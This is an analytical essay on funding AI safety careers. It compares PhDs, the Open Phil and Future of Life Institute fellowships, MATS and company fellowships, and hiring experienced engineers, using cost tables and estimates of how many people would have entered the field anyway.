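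Gleave and the critic agree that a PhD student's mentor matters more than almost anything else. In the good PhD Gleave describes, the student hears an expert's opinion of each new idea within a week, while the critic describes a student who waits a year for an anonymous reviewer. Gleave thinks a job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. The study of dismissed German mathematicians also found that better professors greatly improved their students' prospects. A funder therefore shouldn't value all PhDs equally, and could reasonably fund one student but turn down another with the same grades because of who would supervise them.

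The critic also argues that nobody needs the certificate. Employers in machine learning and AI safety want to see good work, and the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study models' internal workings, have no graduate degrees. These two examples show that it's possible to succeed without one, but they don't show that it's common. Government agencies tend to care more about degrees, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, and professors need a doctorate. For most research jobs, though, a funder should value a PhD for what the student learns and produces.

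The student's research may not be worth much. The critic thinks only a few academic papers affect the world, partly because people outside AI companies don't know which problems have become urgent. An academic can invent a problem, become convinced that it matters and spend years on it. Pressure to publish makes this worse, since a supervisor may consider whether an idea would make a popular paper before considering whether it would help with safety. The critic makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects a company to use straight away.

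Many students are also unhappy. Gleave agrees with the critic about this, although he suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be just as badly off. This should concern funders for practical as well as human reasons, because the damage can reduce what a person produces for years afterwards.

The critic offers one argument for PhDs based on their counterfactual effect. When a safety organisation fills a job, it usually turns away other applicants who also care about safety, so the hire adds only the difference between that person and the runner-up. A doctoral student may take a university place from someone with no interest in safety, which adds a whole safety researcher to the field. This is a good reason to favour PhDs over competing for existing jobs, but a weaker one for a funder, because a funder can also pay a nonprofit to create a new position.

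People can also combine different kinds of training. A commenter under the critic's post calls a PhD the easiest source of research funding for anyone without a doctorate, and points out that students can attend fellowships during their PhD. The critic would rather people tried a fellowship or a job first, because what they learn there can help them decide whether to start a PhD at all. That order is also cheaper for a funder, who pays for a few months before committing to several years.

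### Access to models and freedom to choose problems

University researchers can't inspect or change the internal workings of the most advanced closed models, and can't use unreleased ones at all. They also have much less computing power than AI companies, which the critic called a "medium-sized deal". A student can show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at full scale.

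That second step takes time and depends on a stranger's interest, so it is most damaging if transformative AI arrives early. Students can avoid it in some research, such as studying the internals of small models, building tests, attacking models to find their faults, or working on theory. They can also afford small fine-tuning runs, which adjust an existing model with a little extra training.

Funders can solve part of the problem by paying for more computing. A doctoral student supported by the Future of Life Institute gets $10,000 for travel and computing for the whole PhD, while MATS allows a fellow up to $16,000 for computing in a single month. The difference is large even if the student can also use a university cluster. Another $50,000 for computing would add less than a quarter to the $210,000 that the institute pays before tuition, and it might allow a student to test an idea properly.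 Such a grant would not let the student examine the internals of a company's unreleased model, but an internship might. Gleave recommends that students spend time with safety teams at companies or nonprofits.

The two sides also differ on how much freedom PhD students have. Gleave says that a student with a hands-off adviser can work on almost anything. The critic replies that some professors hire students for specific projects they have grants for, and that others micromanage. Even a relaxed supervisor will probably stop an idea they hate.

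A fellowship that pays students directly should give them more freedom to choose a topic, because the adviser no longer has to pay their salary from a project grant. In a rich department this may be the fellowship's main effect, since a strong applicant would often have done a PhD anyway, but on whatever topic the adviser had money for. A funder can check this before awarding the fellowship by asking the student and the adviser separately what the student would work on without it.

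### Whether supervisors can guide work on the core problem

Some people who work on alignment have a deeper objection. They distinguish the faults of today's models from what they see as the core problem, which is getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its designers intended. They think nobody has a promising approach to the core problem yet, so the field needs people who will look for new ones. They doubt that machine-learning professors can guide that search, because few of them work on the core problem.

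In most sciences a student can learn what good work looks like from journals, conferences and senior researchers. The critics argue that no such community exists for the core problem, so a student who pleases reviewers is probably working on something else. A professor may sincerely promise a student freedom and still steer them towards projects that will produce a paper. One critic knew roughly a dozen of the academics whom the Future of Life Institute lists as interested in existential safety. He guessed that only one or two of them would be happy to supervise a student doing truly exploratory research, though he said he could be wrong.

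Gleave gives this objection some support. He thinks a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work but teaches them very little about judging whether the result would matter for safety. He suggests students learn to judge this at safety workshops and shared offices, or in a department where other students care about alignment.

How much this should worry a funder depends on the kind of research it wants. If useful safety research is mostly experiments on existing models, a good machine-learning professor can teach nearly all of it. Even an ordinary PhD trains students to compare their method with a simple baseline and to repeat experiments before believing the results, which people without that training often fail to do. If the funder wants new approaches to the core problem, a student might do better under a mathematician or philosopher who agrees from the start that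 publications don't matter much. The critics are less convincing about who else could supervise such students. Paying talented people for three years without a mentor has most of the drawbacks of independent research.

### What the Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, tested one way of funding PhDs at a reasonable scale through its AI fellowship. Its list of fellowship grants, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, shows five classes, from 2018 to 2022. The fellowship looked for students who were excellent at machine learning and interested in the long-term effects of AI, and it let them decide what to work on. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) describes it as open to students interested in any research topic within AI.

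The table uses the latest published amounts, all of which are estimates because tuition and exchange rates could change.

| Class | Fellows | Total over five years | Average per fellow | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 | More than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | More than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | More than 380 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 397 |
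| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Not given |
| All | 40 | $8,710,000 | $218,000 | |

Two of these amounts changed after the awards. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists $1,135,000 for the first class, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists the higher figure. For 2021, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists $1,300,000 for five people. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists a reduced total of $1,000,000 for four but still profiles all five. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of one fellow, so one of the five may have declined the award or given it up, but Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the change.

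The average of $218,000 is less than a five-year PhD would cost on the fellowship's terms. Asya Bergal's call for applications to the last class, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Each year included a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses, plus tuition and fees. Five years would therefore cost $250,000 before tuition and fees. If a university charged $30,000 a year, the total would be $400,000.

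The average is lower partly because some fellows were well into their PhDs when they won. Under the terms in UCSB GradPost, support ran from the year of selection to the end of the student's fifth year. The 2022 average is also low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 11 fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). If the published total leaves out the institute's half, Open Philanthropy paid for the equivalent of 8.5 fellows, at about $216,000 each.

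Later-year students deserve more attention from funders who expect transformative AI early. A student with two years left costs $100,000 on these terms, before tuition, compared with $250,000 for a new student. If the median arrival date is four years away, the later-year student has a 71% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and the new student has a 42% chance. But a student in year four would almost certainly finish without the money, so a grant would be worth making only if it moved the student into safety research. By then, many students have already settled on a thesis topic.

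### What the fellows' careers can show

The profiles on Open Philanthropy's class pages describe the fellows only as they were when they won. They show what kind of researcher the money went to, but they don't include outcomes a funder would like to know, such as how many fellows now do safety research, how many left their PhDs early and how soon they produced something notable.

Of the 41 people profiled, about 15 described work on safety or on making AI act according to human values and preferences. Only seven of the 30 in the first four classes did so, compared with eight of the 11 in 2022. (This is a rough count, and a generous reader could add several people who worked on robustness or interpretability. It leaves out Ethan Perez, who wanted AI to answer questions that people can't, although knowing whether to trust such answers is an important safety problem.)

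The early classes reflected the programme's design. When someone on a forum described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, replied that most of them weren't. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) lists both Dan Hendrycks, who was studying what safe AI requires, and Cody Coleman, who was making state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. A funder who fears that AI is advancing too fast might see some of this research as a downside.

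Open Philanthropy was paying for a community as well as research. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, and hoped they would find the best ways to improve how AI turns out. Some of the value could therefore be hard to observe, such as when a talented student takes up safety years later because of people they met through the programme.

At least two fellows produced safety research less than two years after their awards. Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, two of the Future of Life Institute fellows who co-wrote the 2023 paper on human feedback, were also in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class, and Chen hadn't started her PhD when she won that award. Because both funders supported them, Open Philanthropy can't credit the paper to its programme alone.

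Gleave was also a fellow in the same class. He later founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that develops new alignment research agendas, which is close to the best outcome a funder of PhDs could hope for. But he won the award in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley, so it can't have paid for much of his training. By then he had already shown that an opponent behaving almost randomly could defeat a trained AI player.

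His case is an extreme version of a problem with the whole programme, which chose people who tend to have impressive careers whoever pays their stipend. The first four classes had 30 named fellows, fewer than 3% of the more than 1,130 applicants. Some already had remarkable records. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison was a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Bergal's call even welcomed students who already had funding. A complete list of the fellows' present jobs would show that Open Philanthropy could recognise talent, but not what difference its money made.

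The strongest rejected applicants would be a better comparison. If Open Philanthropy kept its rankings, it could check whether fellows are more likely than these runners-up to work on safety now. But both groups would be small. Suppose half of the 41 fellows now did safety research, compared with 30% of 41 equally strong runners-up. That gap of 20 percentage points would be a huge effect for a stipend, yet chance alone could produce one that large about 6% of the time.

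The cost per additional safety researcher depends on the size of that effect. It was about $2.2 million if the award led one fellow in ten to a safety career they wouldn't otherwise have had, and about $440,000 if it did so for half of them. Neither estimate includes the value of safety research that fellows did during their PhDs, or of bringing fellows together.

Open Philanthropy doesn't say on the 2022 page that this would be the last class, or give a reason for stopping. The timing suggests that a funding pause may have been the reason. Applications for the previous two classes had closed in October, and in November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused its funding for long-term causes after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell, according to Longterm Wiki. Staffing may also explain it, since Daniel Dewey investigated the grants for the first four classes, once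 with a colleague, and the 2022 page doesn't name an investigator. Both explanations are guesses, and nothing in the record shows that Open Philanthropy stopped because it thought the fellowship had failed or because it expected AI sooner.

### The Future of Life Institute's fellowships

The Future of Life Institute required its technical fellows to work on existential safety from the start, whereas Open Philanthropy looked for brilliant machine-learning students who might come to work on safety. The institute has also asked for an adviser who will confirm that they support the student's safety work. Both funders supported the same five people in 2022, all of whom were among the eight in that year's class whose profiles described safety research.

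For a funder worried about early arrival, the institute's approach has a clear advantage because its students can do relevant research during the PhD, so the delay matters much less. Its weakness is that the funding may change little, since someone who already has a safety project and a willing adviser might well have done the same research on a university stipend. Open Philanthropy's approach probably had a lower success rate, but each success was more likely to be a person the field would otherwise have missed.

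The Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows* describes slightly less generous terms than Open Philanthropy's. The stipend is the same, but the institute provides a total of $10,000 for expenses, while Open Philanthropy paid that amount every year. Over five years, the institute pays $40,000 less per student, excluding tuition.

By late 2025 the institute had three programmes, one each for technical PhD students, technical postdoctoral researchers, and PhD students working on US-China AI governance. Applications last closed on 21 November 2025 for the PhD programmes and on 5 January 2026 for the postdoctoral one.

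The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* announces a pause for autumn 2026 but gives no date for the end of the institute's review. The institute says it is proud of its fellows and that they have advanced important research and joined leading institutions, though it gives no numbers. The notice doesn't mention when transformative AI might arrive, so the pause doesn't support the view that PhDs take too long, and any motive read into it would be a guess.

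Even a short pause delays new fellows by a full year, because universities admit doctoral students annually. If the institute reopened applications in autumn 2027, its next fellows would probably start in 2028 and finish a five-year PhD in 2033. Students who would have applied in 2026 can still start in 2027 with money from a university or another funder. The number who do safety research anyway would be useful evidence for the institute's review.

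Other funding for PhD students is still available. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on problems that arise when several AI systems interact with each other and with people, chose 14 doctoral fellows for 2026 from 240 applications. That is about 6% of applicants, at least twice the share that Open Philanthropy accepted in its first four classes. Some of the 226 rejected applicants must have been nearly as good as the fellows. If the foundation records its rankings now and checks on both groups in 2029, it could learn something about the effects of its fellowships while most of the fellows are still students.

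## Short research fellowships

Most people who complete a short AI safety fellowship stay in the field, and a place costs far less than a PhD. Estimating how many would have worked in AI safety anyway is much harder.

### From application to job

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. It had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS added a third yearly cohort in autumn 2026.

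Selection takes months. For the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027, MATS closed applications on 6 September and planned to send offers by mid-November. Applicants describe their background and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI models may then have to take standardised tests of research taste and programming, and the programming test takes three to five hours. People who get through apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview the applicants they like and rank them, the applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

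Fellows have varying amounts of choice over their research problem. In one large MATS stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out, and from the second week each fellow works with whoever pitched the project they chose. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and the fellows decide how to pursue it. Elsewhere, mentor and fellow choose a topic together.

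MATS fellows should get at least an hour a week with their mentor, twice the minimum that Gleave thinks most people need. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. So they get the attention that independent researchers lack. But a fellow who picks from a list of other people's ideas gets less practice at having their own, which matters for whether a fellowship can train research leads.

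Over the 12 weeks, fellows write a research plan and present a poster, but papers usually come later. Fellows who stayed on after the ten-week programme in early 2024 told MATS that by the end of it they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results.

That is why MATS has an extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who can stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time people spend at MATS. Mentors are less involved by then, and fellows make more of the decisions themselves.

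The typical MATS fellow therefore trains for at least nine months, while the break-even examples assumed three. If fellows became fully productive only after nine months, the multiplier for a five-year PhD would fall from 2.28 to 2.09 if the median date for transformative AI is four years away, and from 1.32 to 1.28 if it is 12 years away. This hardly changes the comparison, especially since fellows do useful research during the extension.

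Finding a job can take several more months. Of the 36 people in the 2024 extension, 18 answered when MATS followed up about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, many of them as independent researchers, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. Someone who applies in September, stays for a six-month extension and then spends four months looking for work will start a safety job about 18 months after applying.

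Kairos, a nonprofit that runs several training programmes, used to estimate that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. But the new estimate covers only the participants Kairos already considered most promising, perhaps the top tenth in its largest programme, so funders can't assume it holds for an average fellow.

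### Fellowships at AI companies and a part-time alternative

Anthropic pays its fellows much more than MATS does. It offered fellows starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000, while a MATS fellow in winter 2027 gets $19,200 for 12 weeks. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the company also provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that fit the company's research priorities and aim to publish a paper.

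OpenAI began a pilot fellowship on 14 September 2026. According to the unsigned blog post *OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, it runs until 5 February 2027 and offers outside researchers mentoring, a monthly stipend and computing resources, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services. Company fellowships may therefore be less helpful than doctoral students had hoped if they want to study unreleased models.

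SPAR, which Kairos runs, is cheap to expand because it is part-time and remote, and has traditionally paid no stipend. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Participants can try research without leaving a degree or a job, and some go on to a full-time fellowship.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Size | Main purpose |
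|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks full-time, then 6–12 months for most | $19,200, plus housing and meals | $24,000, or more in technical tracks | 120 in summer 2026 | To get strong candidates into safety careers faster |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months full-time | About $67,000 | About $15,000 a month | Over 200 since early 2025 | To publish research on the company's safety priorities |
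| OpenAI's safety fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Included | Pilot | To support outside safety research |
| SPAR | Part-time | Traditionally none | Limited | Over 500 a round | To give many newcomers a first research project |

As the company programmes grow, more of the people MATS turns down can get a similar start from Anthropic or OpenAI at no cost to charities. Funding one more MATS place then makes less difference, even if MATS trains people just as well as before.

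### What alumni do afterwards

In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. The same percentage said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

The 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni, so about 85 others didn't answer. The share of all alumni who worked on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range, but people with a good job in the field have more reason to answer a survey about their success than people who gave up.

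Later figures are similar. When raising money for its 2026 programmes, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety. It now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The share has held up impressively while the programme has grown so much. However, the categories differ slightly, and the newest one may include security jobs that the 2024 survey would have left out.

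*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the only large count by an outsider of how many fellows stay in the field. Clay looked through 647 profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. But he worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of an AI safety job. The dataset covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and anyone who has left the field has less reason to do that. It also includes some people who were still fellows at the time.

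Clay found that 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one he was looking at. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. These shares will rise, because recent fellows have had little time to start a second programme. Clay thought this pattern was inefficient, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more advanced than the rest. A grantmaker replied that some people may need six months to change career when others need three. If so, a funder should count the cost of both fellowships when working out what it paid for that person's career.

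Publication rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. It later wrote that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows had published work. Both figures can be true, because the programme has grown and recent fellows may still be writing. But a funder would learn nothing by comparing Anthropic's 80% with MATS's figure for a different group at a different stage. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* points out that job-offer and placement figures for the same programme can differ between web pages.

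### Why a high placement rate may mean little

Selective programmes would have high placement rates even if they taught people nothing. Pivotal, another fellowship, accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, once said it accepted about 15%. MATS's ideal applicant already knows the field as well as someone who has taken an introductory course, has done research at postgraduate level and badly wants a safety career. Many people like that would start safety careers without help.

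Kidd largely agrees. He says that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, and that MATS aims more to speed up careers than to convert people to the field. He thinks the realistic alternative for most fellows is to apply for a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That would usually be slower, and some people would give up.

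A placement may also add less to the field than it appears, because the employer might otherwise have hired a runner-up who also cared about safety. The field gains more when a fellow fills a job that would have stayed empty or starts something new.

A funder can use the break-even calculation to value an earlier start. Suppose a fellowship's only effect is that someone starts their safety career six months sooner. If the chance of transformative AI is the same every year and the median is four years away, those six months are about 8% of the working time a new researcher can expect before it arrives. Twelve such fellows would then be worth one additional researcher. If the median is 12 years away, it would take about 35. A funder who expects transformative AI later should therefore care mainly about whether a fellowship brings in people who would otherwise never have joined the field, while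 one who expects it soon can also justify the fellowship by the time it saves.

Fellows' own accounts of how a programme affected their careers are useful but not very reliable. People find it hard to imagine what they would have done otherwise, and they may feel grateful to a programme that paid for their housing and introduced them to their colleagues. Specific accounts are the most convincing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and he is well placed to know. But Kidd quotes him in an appeal for donations, which is unlikely to include fellows who got little out of the programme.

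### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one, as Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH awards. If many more of the first group work in AI safety two years later, the fellowship is probably the reason.

MATS has no single cut-off, because each stream's mentors rank their own applicants. A researcher could still do the test one stream at a time, comparing the last applicants the mentors accepted with the first ones they turned down. The researcher would then look up everyone in both groups, including people who don't answer surveys, and record whether they work in safety and when they started. The result would be more believable if the researcher published the definition of a safety job before looking at the data, and if whoever classified the jobs didn't know which people were fellows.

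One cohort would be too small to compare fellows just above the cut-off with applicants just below it. Suppose 75% of the fellows and 60% of the applicants end up in AI safety. With 30 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time. With 90 in each group, it would do so about 3% of the time. MATS has run enough cohorts since 2021 to provide 90 in each group, and many of the outcomes already exist, so nobody would have to wait for a new experiment.

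Some rejected applicants will get into MATS later, since it encourages people to reapply, and others will join Anthropic's programme or Pivotal's. The test would therefore compare a place at MATS with whatever people do when they don't get one. A funder deciding whether to pay for more places needs this comparison, but it would understate the loss if every fellowship closed.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only fellows near the cut-off. Some people who run these programmes believe that two or three exceptional participants account for most of a cohort's impact, and those participants are rarely close to rejection. About 10% of MATS alumni have helped to found a safety organisation or research team. If the fellowship's main benefit is that future founders meet co-founders, the comparison could correctly find almost no effect on fellows near the cut-off and still miss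 that benefit. Such a finding would be good evidence about whether to expand MATS from 120 places to 150, but weak evidence about whether the programme should exist.

Choosing fellows by lottery from a pool of strong applicants would give more reliable results than comparing applicants near the cut-off, and those results would apply to a wider range of people. But mentors choose whom they work with, and experienced mentors are hard to find, so MATS has good reason not to make them take someone they didn't want. The comparison near the cut-off doesn't interfere with anyone's choice.

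Kidd says that he would obviously prefer a capable independent team to an internal review. But he worries that the team would need AI safety expertise that is hard to hire, because the real aim is to reduce existential risk. Nobody can observe that reduction in the short term, and easier measures can mislead. This is a good objection to any study that claims to measure the whole value of MATS. A more modest study could test whether fellows are more likely to have a safety job than applicants who narrowly missed a place, which doesn't require a theory of existential risk. Clay asked what proportion of fellows would have entered the field anyway, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work* says that nobody appears to have worked it out.

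### What a fellow costs

When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The summer 2026 programme offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves about $14,000 for housing, food, travel and everything else.

MATS has since increased its support for fellows, with a stipend of $19,200 and an advertised $24,000 for computing in winter 2027. Assuming the other costs haven't changed, an additional fellow now costs about $57,000, or about $81,000 in a technical track if the fellow uses the whole computing allowance of $16,000 a month.

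Kidd's figure probably leaves out the extension. Six more months at the winter stipend would cost $38,400, and three-quarters of fellows stay on, so the extension adds an average of about $29,000 per fellow. That brings the total to roughly $86,000, excluding any computing costs during the extension. The Open Phil AI Fellowship spent an average of $218,000 on each PhD student, about two and a half times as much.

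| Share of people who do safety work only because of the money | MATS, cost per additional researcher | Open Phil AI Fellowship, cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $860,000 | $2.2 million |
| One in two | $170,000 | $440,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth for either programme, and the two may belong in different rows. The PhD fellowship would match MATS on cost if it changed two and a half times as many careers per person funded. This seems unlikely, since it mostly chose students who were already in or about to start a PhD, and few of the early fellows planned to work on safety. But the table counts every additional researcher equally, so PhDs could still be better value if they produce many more research leads.

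### Objections to whom fellowships train and where they go

Most fellowships select for research ability, but critics think the field now has a greater shortage of people with other skills. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the biggest gap was in generalists, who can start organisations, run projects and manage people. Someone who would excel at that work may be rejected from a research fellowship and conclude that AI safety has no place for them. Employers can make this worse by treating a research fellowship as proof of commitment even when hiring for non-research jobs.

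Programmes have begun to respond. MATS added a track for founders and people who build the field, and Kairos helped start a residency for generalists. Both are too new to have useful results.

The shortage may also be narrower than it sounds. Kidd says that MATS hires only about 2% of the people who apply for its operations jobs, so it has no lack of willing candidates. It seems to be harder to find people who can run things and also understand the research well enough to set priorities. A research fellowship is one way to train them, and some who hire for technical teams think it is easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager machine learning. This argument is convincing for jobs leading a research team, but less so for political advocacy or dealing with the press.

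Other critics object that fellowships supply AI companies with talent. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two of those companies now run their own fellowships. The Future of Life Institute says that joining such a company usually does net harm. A funder who agrees would count some of the 75% of MATS alumni who work in the field as failures.

Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Most of those who stayed in AI safety worked for nonprofits. A higher estimate, for MATS alumni only, is that about 10% work on making AI more capable. Defenders of fellowships can fairly reply that the share is small, and that safety teams inside companies can study and influence the most advanced models in ways outsiders can't. These replies won't satisfy someone who thinks a good safety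 team mainly helps a dangerous company look responsible.

The critics also need to know what fellows would have done without the fellowship. People who are good at machine learning can get well-paid jobs at AI companies without a fellowship, and some of the applicants MATS rejects presumably do. Comparing fellows who were narrowly accepted with applicants who were narrowly rejected would show whether the fellows are more or less likely to end up making AI more capable. If they are less likely, MATS is drawing people away from that work, and a funder who fears the AI companies would have a reason to pay for more places.

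## Hiring experienced engineers and mid-career professionals

An engineer with ten years in industry already has many of the practical skills a newcomer picks up in a fellowship. She can navigate a large codebase, tell when a program is badly designed and finish a project without weekly help. A former civil servant knows which agency can act on a problem, and someone who ran operations at a growing start-up has hired people and managed teams. A funder who recruits them doesn't have to pay for the years they spent learning this.

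Experienced engineers and mid-career professionals usually lack knowledge of the problem and contacts in the field, and those going into research may never have had to choose a research question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, AI safety employers often reject experienced applicants early for jobs that seem to fit their background, because they think the applicants lack "context", meaning an understanding of AI safety and of the organisation's priorities. A chief operating officer, for example, may have to choose partners or set a budget that allows for how fast AI might advance, and management experience alone doesn't prepare anyone for that. Employers ask for less context in well-defined jobs such as building IT systems, and some engineering jobs need hardly any. Anthropic's *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* advertised posts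 on its safeguards team with the words "No specific safety experience needed".

### How long an experienced hire takes to settle in

Several studies have followed new software engineers until they produce as much as their colleagues. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017), in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, found that this often takes several weeks. They analysed code from eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows and Office, and surveyed 411 recent hires. They withheld the exact times for confidentiality but published a comparison by experience.

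Hires with more than three years' experience became productive no faster than people in their first job. They took about 20% longer to make their first contribution to the shared code, 6% longer to match existing staff on lines of code changed, and 22% longer to match them on the number of files changed. Rastogi and colleagues point out that every company has its own tools and processes, which even an experienced person has to learn. These measures may understate the value of experience, because senior people may get harder tasks and counting lines of code misses the value of a good design.

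Ahi Dror's *Engineer Onboarding* (2020) gives a longer estimate of three to nine months to full productivity, based on a survey of about 80 engineers and managers. This is weak evidence because the survey came from Swimm, a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* reports that starting remotely during the pandemic slowed new engineers at Google by three to six weeks.

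These figures may now be too high because of AI tools. *EngThrive* (2026) describes an AI assistant that cut the time to a new developer's first pull request (a proposed change to the code) by 65%, mainly by automating set-up and helping people find documentation. But a quick first pull request doesn't guarantee quick progress afterwards. At Microsoft, people who took longer to make their first contribution were generally no slower to catch up after that.

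These studies apply reasonably well to engineers who will build and maintain the software that safety researchers use, but poorly to people who have to decide which experiments to run, because none of the studies measured judgement. Two of the table's three rows therefore rely on guesses. The last two columns show the chance of settling in before transformative AI arrives, assuming the same chance of arrival every year.

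| Kind of hire | Time from first day in the job | Basis | In time if the median is 4 years away | In time if the median is 12 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who builds research software | 3–9 months | Swimm's survey | 88–96% | 96–99% |
| Manager or head of operations | 6–12 months | Guess, allowing time to learn about the field | 84–92% | 94–97% |
| Machine-learning researcher from another area who will lead safety research | 1–3 years | Guess, based on 3–7 years for a newcomer | 59–84% | 84–94% |

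Even the slowest of these hires is more likely to be ready in time than a new student on a five-year PhD, who has a 42% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives if the median arrival date is four years away. The table doesn't include the job search, which can add months.

### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needs. Most interviews concerned technical safety, with fewer on governance. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, found that organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls.

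Organisations look for people who need little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers who can set their own direction. A bad hire would set them back badly, so they rely heavily on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. Fellowships help because they let employers observe a candidate's work over a long period. But several employers thought a three-month project was often too short to distinguish a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some suggested longer assessments. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates.

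A few large organisations had a different problem. They had enough supervisors to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them.

The interviewees also expected AI to make experience more valuable. They said senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI tools, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030.

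Employers still mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. They also wanted more "amplifiers", who manage projects and help researchers get more done. Experienced outsiders could fill many amplifier jobs fairly soon. In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government, which technically strong candidates often lack and can't get from reading.

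The report is a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and MATS Research says it is "not a quantitative study". Nobody measured how much better senior engineers are with AI tools, or counted the jobs that had gone unfilled for lack of a supervisor. MATS chose the organisations. It also runs a training programme and was asking for donations when it published the results, so it had an interest in finding that fellowships matter to employers. The complaint about three-month projects is less flattering to MATS, although it also supports the case for the longer extension that MATS offers. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report on the same subject were.

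The shortage of supervisors is the most believable finding, because Gleave and Lawsen make similar claims from different starting points. If supervisors are scarce, an experienced hire helps more by becoming one. Suppose a research lead can supervise four juniors. A machine-learning researcher who becomes a safety research lead after two years then makes room for four more people, about three years sooner than someone who starts a PhD on the same day could. If the same researcher spends those years working on somebody else's project, the field gains only one worker.

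New hires also take up supervisors' time while they learn. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of 32 studies, reports that some senior developers said mentoring reduced their own productivity. A safety organisation that hires five outsiders at once could therefore slow down for months, even if all five turn out well.

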